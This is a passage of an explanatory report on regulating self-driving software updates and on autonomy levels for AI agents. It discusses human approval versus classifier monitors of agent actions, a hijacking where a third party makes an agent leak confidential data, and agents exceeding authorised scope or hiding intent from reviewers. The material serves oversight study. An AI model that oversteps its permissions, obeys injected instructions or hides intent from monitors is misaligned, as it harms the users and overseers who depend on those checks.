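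Under both texts, the system must drive at least as safely as "a competent and careful human driver", in the words of Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*. The manufacturer has to provide:

- a safety management system, which consists of audited procedures for finding and reducing risks throughout the system's life;
- a safety case with results from simulation, track tests and real roads;
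- monitoring and reports to the authorities after the vehicles are in use;
- a data recorder for safety-relevant events.

The co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This suits learned planners, because a network could do well on any fixed list of tests and fail elsewhere. But authorities will need enough expertise to find the gaps in a manufacturer's argument. When Switzerland asked which authorities must have this expertise, the United Kingdom replied that only the one granting the approval must, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records. Under the 1958 agreement, a weak assessment in one country could therefore put cars on the roads of many others.

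The rules on users leave some questions open about handing back control. In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC proposed that a system should reduce its control gradually as the user takes over, and increase it again if the car becomes unsafe. If the user was not properly engaged by the end of the available time, the system would normally stop the handover and bring the car to a minimal risk condition. They also wanted to correct wording that could be read as requiring the system to begin a handover whenever the user asks, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A manufacturer that replaces the planner would have to test these transitions again, because the user and the new planner briefly share control of the car.

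The rules on changes are also unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group's list for further discussion includes "system updates and thresholds", so how large a change must be to need new evidence is still under discussion. Britain has raised the possibility of approving a driving system separately from the car. A supplier could then avoid repeating the same assessment for every model that uses its software, but the supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and legal responsibility for an update might be unclear.

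Japan has asked the group to consider end-to-end systems in particular, because investigators may be unable to reproduce a network's decision or find the cause of a crash. According to GlobalAutoRegs, governments and companies broadly agreed in their replies that Regulation 185 already applies to such systems and that they should not be a special case. They also considered explainability important. These positions are compatible if regulators require the same level of safety from every planner but accept different evidence for it. For a network, that evidence may have to include many more test scenes and data from a better recorder. The group's agenda for December 2026 includes end-to-end systems and an item called "SAE J3016-2026". GlobalAutoRegs gives no details of that item, but its name suggests that a new edition of the levels standard has been published or soon will be.

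### Monitoring after release

Some errors will appear only when customers use the new planner, so a careful manufacturer releases it to a small group of cars first. Suppose the old planner made a dangerous error every 10,000 miles on average. If 1,000 cars with the new planner each drive 20 miles a day, they cover 200,000 miles in ten days and would make about 20 dangerous errors at the old rate. If they make 40, the manufacturer has strong evidence that something is wrong and can stop the release. Counting deaths would not help over that distance, because the manufacturer would expect only 0.002 of them at the average US rate.

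This works only if the chosen events indicate danger. The European Commission presented research on two candidates, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time to collision, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from an American study of ordinary drivers. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the results as 0.883 for distance and 0.832 for time to collision, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.883 means that if a crash and a stretch of normal driving were picked at random, the crash would rank as more dangerous by distance about 88% of the time.

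People were driving in those crashes, and a learned planner may crash in different ways. It could keep generous gaps for months and then run a red light on an empty road, where neither measure would give warning. After changing the planner, the manufacturer has to check that its warning signs still predict the errors that matter.

The Commission has proposed linking monitoring results explicitly to corrections and, where necessary, to a review of the approval. It also wants manufacturers to have an emergency plan for failures across a whole fleet, which are a particular concern with software because thousands of cars may make the same error on the same day. The plan could include going back to the old planner, provided that it still works with everything else the update changed.

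### The United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and none of those standards sets a general test for a planner's decisions. A company can therefore send a new planner to its customers without federal approval. NHTSA can investigate afterwards, and if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, it can seek a recall, which for software is often another update.

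In early 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because its Full Self-Driving software let them roll slowly through some stop signs. Engineers had deliberately written that function, so Tesla could disable it. If a learned planner had learned the same behavior from human drivers, Tesla might have had to retrain it or add a separate check, and then test whether the correction had changed anything else.

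NHTSA's October 2025 investigation into traffic violations under Full Self-Driving, which covers about 2.9 million cars, tests how this system works for a learned planner. The 58 initial reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Several of the red-light reports came from a single junction in Joppa, Maryland. Tesla told NHTSA that it had taken action on the problem there. By December 2025 NHTSA had counted 80 violations. It asked Tesla for detailed records and later extended the deadline to 23 February 2026. No recall or closing decision has been reported since.

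Fixing the planner's behavior at one junction is only weak evidence that the problem is fixed elsewhere. Tesla may have retrained the planner on many kinds of traffic lights, or fixed something specific to Joppa. To tell which, NHTSA would need results from similar junctions that Tesla had not used in training.

The American approach lets manufacturers correct a dangerous planner quickly, without waiting for an authority's approval, and lets regulators concentrate on problems that occur in practice. But people on the road are exposed to those problems first. The approach also depends on good reports, and in 2026 NHTSA proposed to continue its incident reporting for Level 2 and automated systems with reduced requirements, focused on safety-critical information.

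The United States may move somewhat closer to the UN approach. It voted for the global technical regulation, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as built around the safety case rather than a single performance figure. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases and on improvements after release, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. Neither step would yet require a manufacturer to submit a new planner for approval.

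Tesla can keep updating its software while NHTSA investigates it. By the time the agency has analysed a set of red-light violations, most of the cars may be running a later version, and NHTSA would need new data to tell whether that version has the same problem.

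## How have the driving levels been carried over to AI agents?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, such as running code or making payments. Ordinary software around the model passes the model's output to the tools and returns the results to the model. Beyond that, definitions differ. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites OpenAI, which calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, which uses the word only for systems in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. A program that follows a fixed script could meet the first definition but not the second.

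Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a bug. The assistant reads the code, edits files in a working copy and runs tests by itself, but asks her before publishing the change to customers. Like the driver of the updated car, she needs to know what the software does alone and what is still her job.

Writers on AI agents turned to the driving levels because their own field had no accepted scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, warn that without one, regulators may apply the same requirements to very different agents, burdening some needlessly and leaving dangerous gaps for others. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles, which predate J3016, and presents J3016 as proof that a scale can serve as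 a basis for both regulation and industry practice. It also cites the "levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence) that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, which treat autonomy as a central measure of capability and risk.

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the think tank Interface, proposes five levels for agents by analogy with Britain's laws on automated vehicles, so that courts deciding liability can judge how much control a user really had.

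### The main schemes

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt J3016 most directly. Their six levels describe how far a system depends on its principal, usually the person or group that directs it:

- A.0, no autonomy: the system acts only as the principal dictates.
- A.1, restricted: it performs a single automated task, and the principal directly oversees everything else.
- A.2, partial: it performs a range of tasks, but the principal must stay engaged and be ready to take control at any time.
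- A.3, intermediate: it performs most tasks independently but needs the principal's input for critical decisions.
- A.4, high: it performs all tasks in certain circumstances, and the principal keeps oversight for when those circumstances no longer hold.
- A.5, full: it performs all tasks without oversight.

The wording resembles J3016's, but some roles are at different levels. A Level 4 car can reach a safe stop without anyone's help, whereas an agent at A.4 relies on a person when it is outside the agreed circumstances. That person's role is closer to the fallback-ready user's at Level 3.

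Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as one of four properties of an AI agent, along with efficacy (how much the agent can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter to people), the complexity of its goals, and its generality. For autonomy, they rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic, at A.3 when it has tools, and a Waymo taxi at A.4. The taxi scores higher on efficacy because it acts physically on the world, but lower on generality because it only drives. These profiles can change when developers give the same model new tools or put it in a new environment.

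*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the user's role. The examples are the paper's own classifications as of June 2025.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Control the user must have | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Helps on request while the user plans | Invoking the agent or approving its actions | Microsoft Copilot |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Taking over at any point | OpenAI Operator |
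| L3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | Giving detailed feedback | GitHub Copilot Agent |
| L4 | Approver | Involves the user only when it is stuck or needs approval | Approving consequential actions and setting the conditions for approval | Devin |
| L5 | Observer | Plans and does everything | An emergency off switch | Voyager |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. In their example, an agent with the same model and tools at every level is asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI. At L1, it suggests search terms while the user does the research. At L3, it drafts a plan, revises it after the user comments, and consults the user on which literature to explore. At L5, it delivers a finished report. An agent can also have a lot of autonomy but little power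 to act, for example if it runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator.

This is close to J3016's rule on design intent, although the level numbers do not match. A Level 3 driving feature must let the user take over, but an L3 agent may offer no way to do so. Its user can pause it and request changes, but the agent makes them.

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, inspect the software around the model without running the agent. They grade five attributes, two about the agent's possible impact and three about oversight.

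| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limited internet, memory and computing power | A container that protects the host computer | Access to the internet and the host computer |
| Order of steps | Fixed in advance | Flexible, up to a limit | Flexible, without a limit |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user on when to stop | Never consults the user |
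| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), written by six people at ExxonMobil, uses two scales. It compares an agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs somebody's approval.

| Level | What the organisation allows | What the agent is capable of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Hands on": one local task each time a person calls it | Perception or simple reasoning |
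| 2 | "Instructions on": advice only, with people taking every action | Reasoning that helps people decide |
| 3 | "Eyes on": multi-step tasks under supervision, with approval, a way to undo actions or another safeguard | Planning and using tools to complete a defined task |
| 4 | "Mind on": open-ended work towards a goal within fixed constraints, without approval of each action | Planning and completing open-ended work from a goal |
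| 5 | "Mind off": independent decisions within policies that people set beforehand | Running and adapting a whole operation |

Reviewers first assess capability, which sets the highest level they may allow. They then lower the allowed level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still unacceptable at level 1, the developers have to redesign the system.

ExxonMobil applied this scheme to a system that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. The system was capable of level 4, but the company allowed only level 3 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data. A second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It was capable of level 3, but the company limited it to advice because nobody can undo the installation of wrongly sized equipment in a well. The two cases show that a company can use the scheme, but not that other reviewers would choose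 the same levels, which Zheng and colleagues leave for future work.

Zheng and colleagues object that scales modelled on the driving levels tend to combine what a system can do with what it is allowed to do. The objection fits A.0 to A.5 well, because most of those definitions state what the system "can" perform. It fits J3016 less well, because J3016 assigns levels by design intent, although it also requires a Level 4 feature to be able to stop safely by itself.

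### One coding assistant, five ratings

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) offers another scale, based on how much the model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three levels, the model first chooses between paths, then chooses tools and their inputs, and then decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it creates and runs new code.

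The table's rating of the coding assistant assumes that the assistant works in a protected container, has a step limit and keeps logs.

| Scheme | Rating | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.3 | It needs the programmer's decision on publishing |
| Feng and colleagues | L4, or L3 if it also consults her on the plan | She approves the result but does not share the work |
| Cihon and colleagues | Higher for actions, middle for the other four attributes | It can run any code, but within limits |
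| Zheng and colleagues | Capable of 3 or 4, allowed 3 | She approves publication, and she can undo the edits |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Highest level | It writes code and runs it |

The assistant is therefore "fully autonomous" in one scheme and under supervision in another, although nobody disputes what it does. Mitchell and colleagues define fully autonomous agents more narrowly in their text than in their table, as those that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". Under that definition, the container and the approval step would probably keep the assistant below the top level.

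The same level number can also mean different things in different schemes. *Data Agents* (2026) borrows J3016's six levels for software that manages and analyses data, but its Level 3 agents work under human supervision, which a Level 3 driving feature does not need. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) stays closer to J3016. Its Level 3 agent works alone in some conditions and decides when to hand control back. A programmer who read only "Level 3" on a product page could not tell whether she had to supervise the agent.

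Giving an agent new powers also changes its rating under some schemes but not others. If the developer connects the assistant to the company's payment system and still requires approval for every payment, it stays at L4 because the user's role is the same. Its efficacy rises on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, and a reviewer at ExxonMobil might lower its allowed level. A level based on the user's role therefore doesn't show how much damage a mistake could do.

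### Where the comparison with driving holds

J3016 lists six subtasks of driving and leaves the choice of destination to people, so it is clear what it means for a system to perform "the whole driving task". A request to an agent comes with no such list. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide an agent's planning into strategic, tactical and operational levels, much like the division of driving behind J3016, but an agent may work on all three. If a programmer asks an agent for a faster app, the agent may have to decide which part should be faster and whether it can remove a feature to achieve that. It is then choosing part of the goal, which corresponds to the destination in driving. Such work has no fixed point at which the system takes over the complete task, which is the boundary between Levels 2 and 3.

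Open-ended tasks can also be long, and small errors add up. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance of getting every step right is:

- 4 steps: 0.99⁴ ≈ 96%
- 50 steps: 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

An agent can catch some of its errors by running tests, so the real figures may be better. Even so, ExxonMobil limited each component of its data-repair system to three or four steps because it considered language models unreliable over longer sequences.

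An operational design domain combines the conditions in which an agent works reliably with its authorised scope, meaning the actions, data and systems it has permission to use. These can differ, as when a coding assistant has permission to edit a payroll program written in a programming language it handles badly. Engineers can enforce authorised scope quite precisely, for example by withholding a password, but it is much harder to describe every kind of request that the assistant handles well. Even a technical boundary may protect less than it seems to. AutoGen, the software framework that Cihon and colleagues studied, runs code by default in a container that shields the host computer but still has access to the internet.

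An agent has to recognise when an action is consequential, much as a car has to detect a lorry. Deleting a folder might remove temporary files or the only copy of a customer's records. Feng and colleagues list recognising consequential actions as an open problem for L4 agents, which need the user's approval only for those actions.

Fallback can be easier for agents than for cars. A car keeps moving while it waits for someone to take over, but the coding assistant can wait all night for the programmer's answer. That advantage disappears when the agent controls something that keeps running, such as a chemical process.

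For an AI agent, the closest substitute for a minimal risk condition, the safe stop in driving, is to restore an earlier state. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) makes this substitution for company software, though it cautions that the transfer from J3016 is "not mechanical". Restoring works well for the assistant's edits because version control keeps every earlier copy of the files. After publication, the programmer can restore the old version of the program, but she cannot take back personal data that the new one exposed. A sent email or a completed payment may have no earlier state to restore.

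Stopping an agent halfway through a task may cause harm. If someone switches off an agent that is moving customer records after it has deleted the originals but before it has saved the copies, the stop makes matters worse. Stopping usually makes a moving car safer, and one general rule can cover most driving situations, but an agent needs a plan for each kind of action. Feng and colleagues leave open what should happen after an emergency shutdown.

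J3016 rates the feature that is driving at the time, but AI agents often work in groups. Zheng and colleagues rated the group of agents in their data-repair system at capability level 4, although each agent reached only level 3. In two of the applications that Cihon and colleagues inspected, one agent consulted a person, but the agents that did the work did not.

Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI agent. If a planning agent asks the coding assistant to fix a bug and approves the result, the assistant remains at L4 because it has an approver, even though no person has approved anything. Anyone relying on L4 for human oversight therefore needs to check whether the approver is a person.

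Neither the driving levels nor the levels for AI agents give a role to people who are not users. A cyclist at a junction can at least see the car, and both have to follow the same traffic rules. With AI agents, Interface points out, people may not know they are dealing with an agent or who is running it. The harm may also be hard to see, as with a lost job opportunity, or become visible only across thousands of cases. Outsiders can also interfere with an agent, as in the hijacking that Mitchell and colleagues describe, where a malicious third party instructs someone else's agent to send out confidential information.

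J3016's division of roles applies fairly well to AI agents, but its bounded task and general safe stop do not. An agent's level is therefore informative only alongside a list of its tools, its permissions and the actions that need approval.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents at all. Their argument has four steps:

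1. Each higher level transfers some control from people to the system.
2. The underlying models produce false and inconsistent output, and more autonomy lets one error lead to others before a person notices.
3. Safety failures also endanger privacy and security, and misplaced trust makes all of these worse.
4. An agent with complete freedom to write and run code could override the remaining human control.

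One paper concludes that agents under partial human control offer a better balance of benefits and risks, based on a review of products, surveys and research sorted by values such as accuracy and safety. It also recognizes benefits of autonomy, such as more help for users with less effort. The review gives reasons to expect more risk at higher levels of autonomy but does not measure how much more.

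A Level 4 airport shuttle on an enclosed track can be safer than a Level 2 car in city traffic, so autonomy alone is a poor guide to danger. Mitchell and colleagues could answer this objection by saying that they are comparing the same system with more or less human control. The example still shows that high autonomy can be acceptable in a narrow domain, and the closest replies to their argument depend on that point.

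Kasirzadeh and Gabriel agree with Mitchell and colleagues that full autonomy is generally undesirable. They make an exception for an agent whose effects are wholly contained and whose capabilities are both robustly aligned with human goals and significantly limited. Such an agent would be very different from the kind Mitchell and colleagues fear, so the disagreement is small.

Feng and colleagues are more open to L5 agents. They accept that the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but think careful development may be justified in a closed environment such as a simulation. They also suggest that an agent might work better alone when the material is too complex for the user to understand. This second exception is weaker, because a user who cannot understand the material will also struggle to tell when to press the off switch, her only control at L5.

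Mirsky questions whether obedience is always safer. A guide dog refuses to walk into traffic even when its handler orders it to, and Mirsky wants artificial teammates to be able to refuse in the same way. The example supports letting an agent decline a dangerous action, but it gives much less support to another of Mirsky's cases, in which a warehouse robot breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. If the dog refuses wrongly, its handler waits at the kerb, whereas a robot that is wrong about the fire has taken explosives out of the only area where people had agreed to let it work. Mitchell and colleagues' position is therefore compatible with letting an agent refuse an action, but not with letting it exceed its authorised scope.

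### Declared and measured levels

If the developer declares the level, as a carmaker does under J3016, users know their role before they start. The developer decides which controls users get, so it is well placed to describe them. Testing could not replace this declaration, because an agent that asked for approval in a hundred tests might still have no rule requiring it to ask the next time.

The objection about incentives applies to agents as well as cars. Users of an L4 agent can also set the approval conditions themselves, and some of the applications Cihon and colleagues inspected are platforms on which customers build agents with varying degrees of autonomy, so the original developer may not know how a customer has configured the product. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by having the deploying organisation set the allowed level.

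Code inspection is cheap, and it carries little risk because nobody has to run the agent. Inspectors can also compare many agents in the same way. In AutoGen, for example, one setting determines whether an agent consults a person always, only about when to stop, or never. Three researchers graded ten AutoGen applications and found that seven contained agents that never consulted the user. The researchers' overall agreement was 0.64, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was 0.65 on the grades for the human in the loop but only 0.30 on those for actions, partly because developers can add tools that do not appear in the framework's settings.

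An inspector also cannot tell from the code how people and the agent behave together. The inspector can check that the coding assistant's publish command always requires a click. But if the language model decides which changes are important enough to need approval, the code shows only that it can ask. Somebody has to run the assistant to learn how often it asks and whether it picks the right changes.

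Feng and colleagues propose an assisted evaluation to determine an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a user gives it approvals in the next round, then advice, and then more help until it reaches that rate. Its level depends on how much help it needed.

This procedure fits poorly with their own view that autonomy is separate from capability. Suppose the coding assistant completes none of 100 tasks alone, because nobody approves publication. It completes 75 when the programmer only approves or rejects changes, and 88 when she also gives advice. It is an L4 agent if the required success rate is 70% and an L3 agent if the rate is 80%, although its design is the same. The test measures how much help the agent needs to succeed, which is useful to know but is not the role the developer designed for the user.

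The declaration states what the programmer is supposed to do, the code shows whether the promised controls exist, and a test shows whether they work. There is little reason to trust a declared level unless someone has also checked the code and tested the controls.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that developers declare an agent's level of autonomy and have an independent body check it. The developer would give the body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, modelled on a safety case, that the agent operates at a certain level and no higher. The body would run its own private tests, then issue a certificate or request changes. It could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

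A certificate could direct safety tests to the parts that matter most at each level, such as long-term planning at L4 and L5. It would not show that the agent is safe, just as a correct driving level does not show that a vehicle is safe. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an L5 agent that can earn money by itself poses similar risks to an L4 agent that can do so after one simple approval. The approval reduces the risk only if the person giving it understands what she is approving.

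Each certificate would apply to one set of technical specifications, including the model, prompts and tools, and to one environment. A change to any of these could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to resubmit the agent, though minor updates would go through a faster procedure. This is stricter than J3016, under which the overnight update did not change the car's level. But Feng and colleagues do not define a minor update. Replacing the language model may take a single line of code, yet it can change which actions the agent treats as important enough to need approval.

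## How is an AI agent reclassified, and can a person still stop it?

Reclassifying an AI agent means working out again, after a change, what the agent does by itself and what people still have to do. For cars, J3016's five questions do this. Agents do such varied work that it is easier to start with one job. Paying invoices is a convenient one because most mistakes cost a definite amount of money.

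Suppose a company uses a script that compares each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record. If all three agree under its written rules, the script prepares a payment. It passes the other invoices to a clerk, who sorts them out by hand. She also approves every payment before it goes to the bank. The company is considering three changes:

- (a) A language-model agent replaces the script, and the clerk still approves each payment.
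- (b) A learned classifier replaces the clerk's approval. This is a second model that allows or blocks each payment the agent proposes.
- (c) The agent and the clerk both stay, but the company upgrades the agent's language model and leaves its permissions as they were.

Only (b) removes a person's role by design. After (a) or (c), the clerk still has the same job but may no longer be able to do it properly.

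### Five questions to ask after a change

1. Which steps does the agent now perform?
2. Who checks those steps, and does the check come before they take effect?
3. Who acts when the agent fails or meets something it cannot handle?
4. What limits the agent's scope?
5. How can someone stop the agent, and what state does it leave behind?

These questions are adapted from J3016 and are not a published standard. The question about steps corresponds to vehicle motion, the one about checks to detection and response, and the one about failure to fallback. The question about scope combines the operational design domain with the agent's permissions. J3016 has no separate question about stopping, but an agent needs one because a safe stop is different for each kind of action.

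Published schemes for agents support the choice of questions. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* scores agents on supervision, authority to act, reach into other systems and reversibility, among other things, and recommends a new assessment after any change in an agent's capabilities, tools or setting. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, distinguish autonomy, which concerns the person's role, from agency, which is what the system can perceive and affect. They treat reversibility as a property of the action itself, so a payment is equally hard to recover whether a person or a classifier approved it.

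For failures, Safin and Balta describe "escalation", in which the agent pauses and hands a case to a person because it has reached its limits. The clerk's approval is a checkpoint, which they contrast with escalation because the agent pauses at a fixed step, however confident it is.

The table applies the questions to the invoice system.

| Question | Script and clerk | (a) Agent and clerk | (b) Agent and classifier | (c) Upgraded agent and clerk |
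|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps performed | Matching by written rules | Matching, including unclear invoices | As in (a) | As in (a), but some decisions may differ |
| Who checks | Clerk, before payment | Clerk, before payment | Classifier, before payment | Clerk, before payment |
| Who acts on failure | Clerk | Clerk | Whoever the company appoints | Clerk |
| Limits on scope | Code and account permissions | Account permissions | Account permissions | Account permissions |
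| How a person stops a payment | Withholds approval | Withholds approval | Pauses the agent or withdraws its access | Withholds approval |

### A new agent with the same clerk

In case (a), the least visible change is in the limits on scope. The script could do only what its code contained, so it hardly mattered if its account with the payment system also had permission to change suppliers' bank details. An agent using the same account could change those details. The company should therefore reduce the account's permissions before it replaces the script, even though the job is the same.

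The clerk's work also changes. The script sent her an invoice when a rule failed, so she knew what to look for, such as a price €40 above the order. The agent resolves many of these cases itself and shows her a finished payment. Its explanation may be fluent, but she still has to check it against the documents.

She may also have far more payments to approve. An eight-hour day has 28,800 seconds, so without breaks she has:

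- 400 approvals: 28,800 / 400 = 72 seconds each
- 4,000 approvals: 28,800 / 4,000 = 7.2 seconds each

In 72 seconds she can open the invoice, compare it with the order and check the bank account against the supplier's file, but in 7.2 seconds she can only read the supplier's name and the amount. The company might reach 4,000 invoices without deciding to weaken her role, because the agent made it cheap to process invoices from other offices too.

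If a proper check takes 60 seconds, one clerk can make 480 a day, and checking 4,000 payments a day would take nine clerks. A clerk working alone who checks 480 at random sees only 12% of the payments and can expect to catch at most 12% of the wrong ones. She would do better to check the largest payments. If the largest tenth accounted for 80% of the money, she could check all 400 of them at 72 seconds each, but she would miss errors in the smaller payments.

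### What approval rates reveal

The best data on how people use such approvals come from coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which ask permission before running certain commands. Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and 93% according to its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 97. To learn whether reviewers are checking, somebody has to show them requests they should refuse.

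Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

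The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a clerk who pays out her employer's money. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic also published the result to support a product that replaces the prompts.

People did much better in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Under a human-in-the-loop design, participants approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they were shown in prompts, or about 40%. They approved 46% under a more automatic design and 67% when the agent followed rules they had written themselves. The analysis was exploratory, and participants with their own rules saw only the actions those rules referred to them, so these figures don't show which design makes people more careful.

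The two experiments differ in too many ways to show what caused the gap between 14% and 60%. With results this far apart, the invoice company cannot take its clerk's catch rate from another study. It can measure the rate by planting known errors in her queue and blocking those payments from going out. If she catches 50 of 60 planted errors over a few months, her true rate is probably between 72% and 91%.

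Reports of actual damage suggest that approval goes wrong in two ways. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that the user's review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, which some users choose to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A few reports evidently belong to both groups. The collection cannot show how often approval fails, since people seldom write a report when nothing has gone wrong.

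*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A year of approvals therefore may not show that a company's agent is reliable. The study also recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes other principles for approval screens, including restating the person's intent, tying the approval to one exact action and showing the consequence. The clerk's screen might show a payment of €4,800 to a bank account the company has never used, for an order worth €4,300. She could check those details, which a prompt like "Run payment job 212?" would leave out. If the agent changed the amount after she approved it, her approval would lapse.

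People may also pay more attention to fewer, larger decisions. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans probably came from users who wanted a different solution, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch something dangerous. It does show that the same people who click through small requests will stop and read a plan.

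### A classifier in place of the clerk

Case (b) already has close equivalents in software development. *Auto-review*, a documentation page for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes a second agent that reviews Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox, the restricted area in which it works. Only the reviewer changes, while the sandbox, the approval policy and the limits on files and network access stay the same. In terms of the five questions, OpenAI has kept the limits on scope but given the checking to a model.

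*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex performed 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, where they needed no approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user, who would otherwise have had to deal with all 720 requests.

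Anthropic's equivalent, auto mode, appeared on 24 March 2026 and became available to all Claude Code users in July, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). In August the company made it the default for new sessions on several paid plans. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot influence the decision.

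The developers have published these results:

| Test | Who measured | Cases | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands, as shown to the testers | Anthropic and a vendor | 1,053 | Classifier 89%, people 13.6% |
| Real actions beyond what the user had authorised | Anthropic | 52 | Classifier 83% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | Anthropic | 1,000 | Classifier 94.3% |
| Synthetic attacks, after improvements | Apollo Research, with Anthropic | Not stated | Classifier 93% |
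| Synthetic actions beyond the user's intent | OpenAI | Not stated | Reviewing agent 90.3% |

The 52 real cases are probably closest to an invoice agent that takes too much initiative, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

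The comparison with the testers is the strongest evidence for removing the human approver. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the number stopped only from 937 to 943 of the 1,053.

If those rates held for invoices, case (b) would be an improvement on an overloaded clerk. If 8 of 4,000 payments a day were wrong, a clerk who catches 13.6% of them would let about seven through, and a classifier that catches 89% would let about one through. But the testers saw commands that were clearly dangerous, while a wrong invoice may look ordinary. A classifier can also repeat the same mistake. If it does not recognise one supplier's duplicate invoices, it may allow them all, whereas a clerk who missed the first might well notice the third.

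Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have based that choice on the task. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data.

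In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's broader safety claims. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Trębacz and colleagues write that their reviewer does not guarantee security or protect against a model that strategically hides its intent.

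Even with a good classifier, the company has to assign someone to receive blocked payments, answer suppliers who complain and halt the agent when something fails. Payments used to wait for the clerk's approval, but now any payment the classifier doesn't block goes ahead unless someone stops it. At the 0.4% rate at which Anthropic's classifier blocked harmless actions by Anthropic employees' agents, 4,000 payments a day would produce about 16 false alarms. One person could handle those, but only if it is part of her job and she has the authority to halt the agent.

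The published schemes all account for this change. Safin and Balta say that removing a checkpoint moves the person from approver towards observer, and that giving a human sub-task to another agent increases autonomy. At Zheng and colleagues' supervised level, a payment sent immediately without a person's approval would need some other safeguard. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* gives a top score to full authority to execute transactions, and a single top score puts a system in the highest risk tier.

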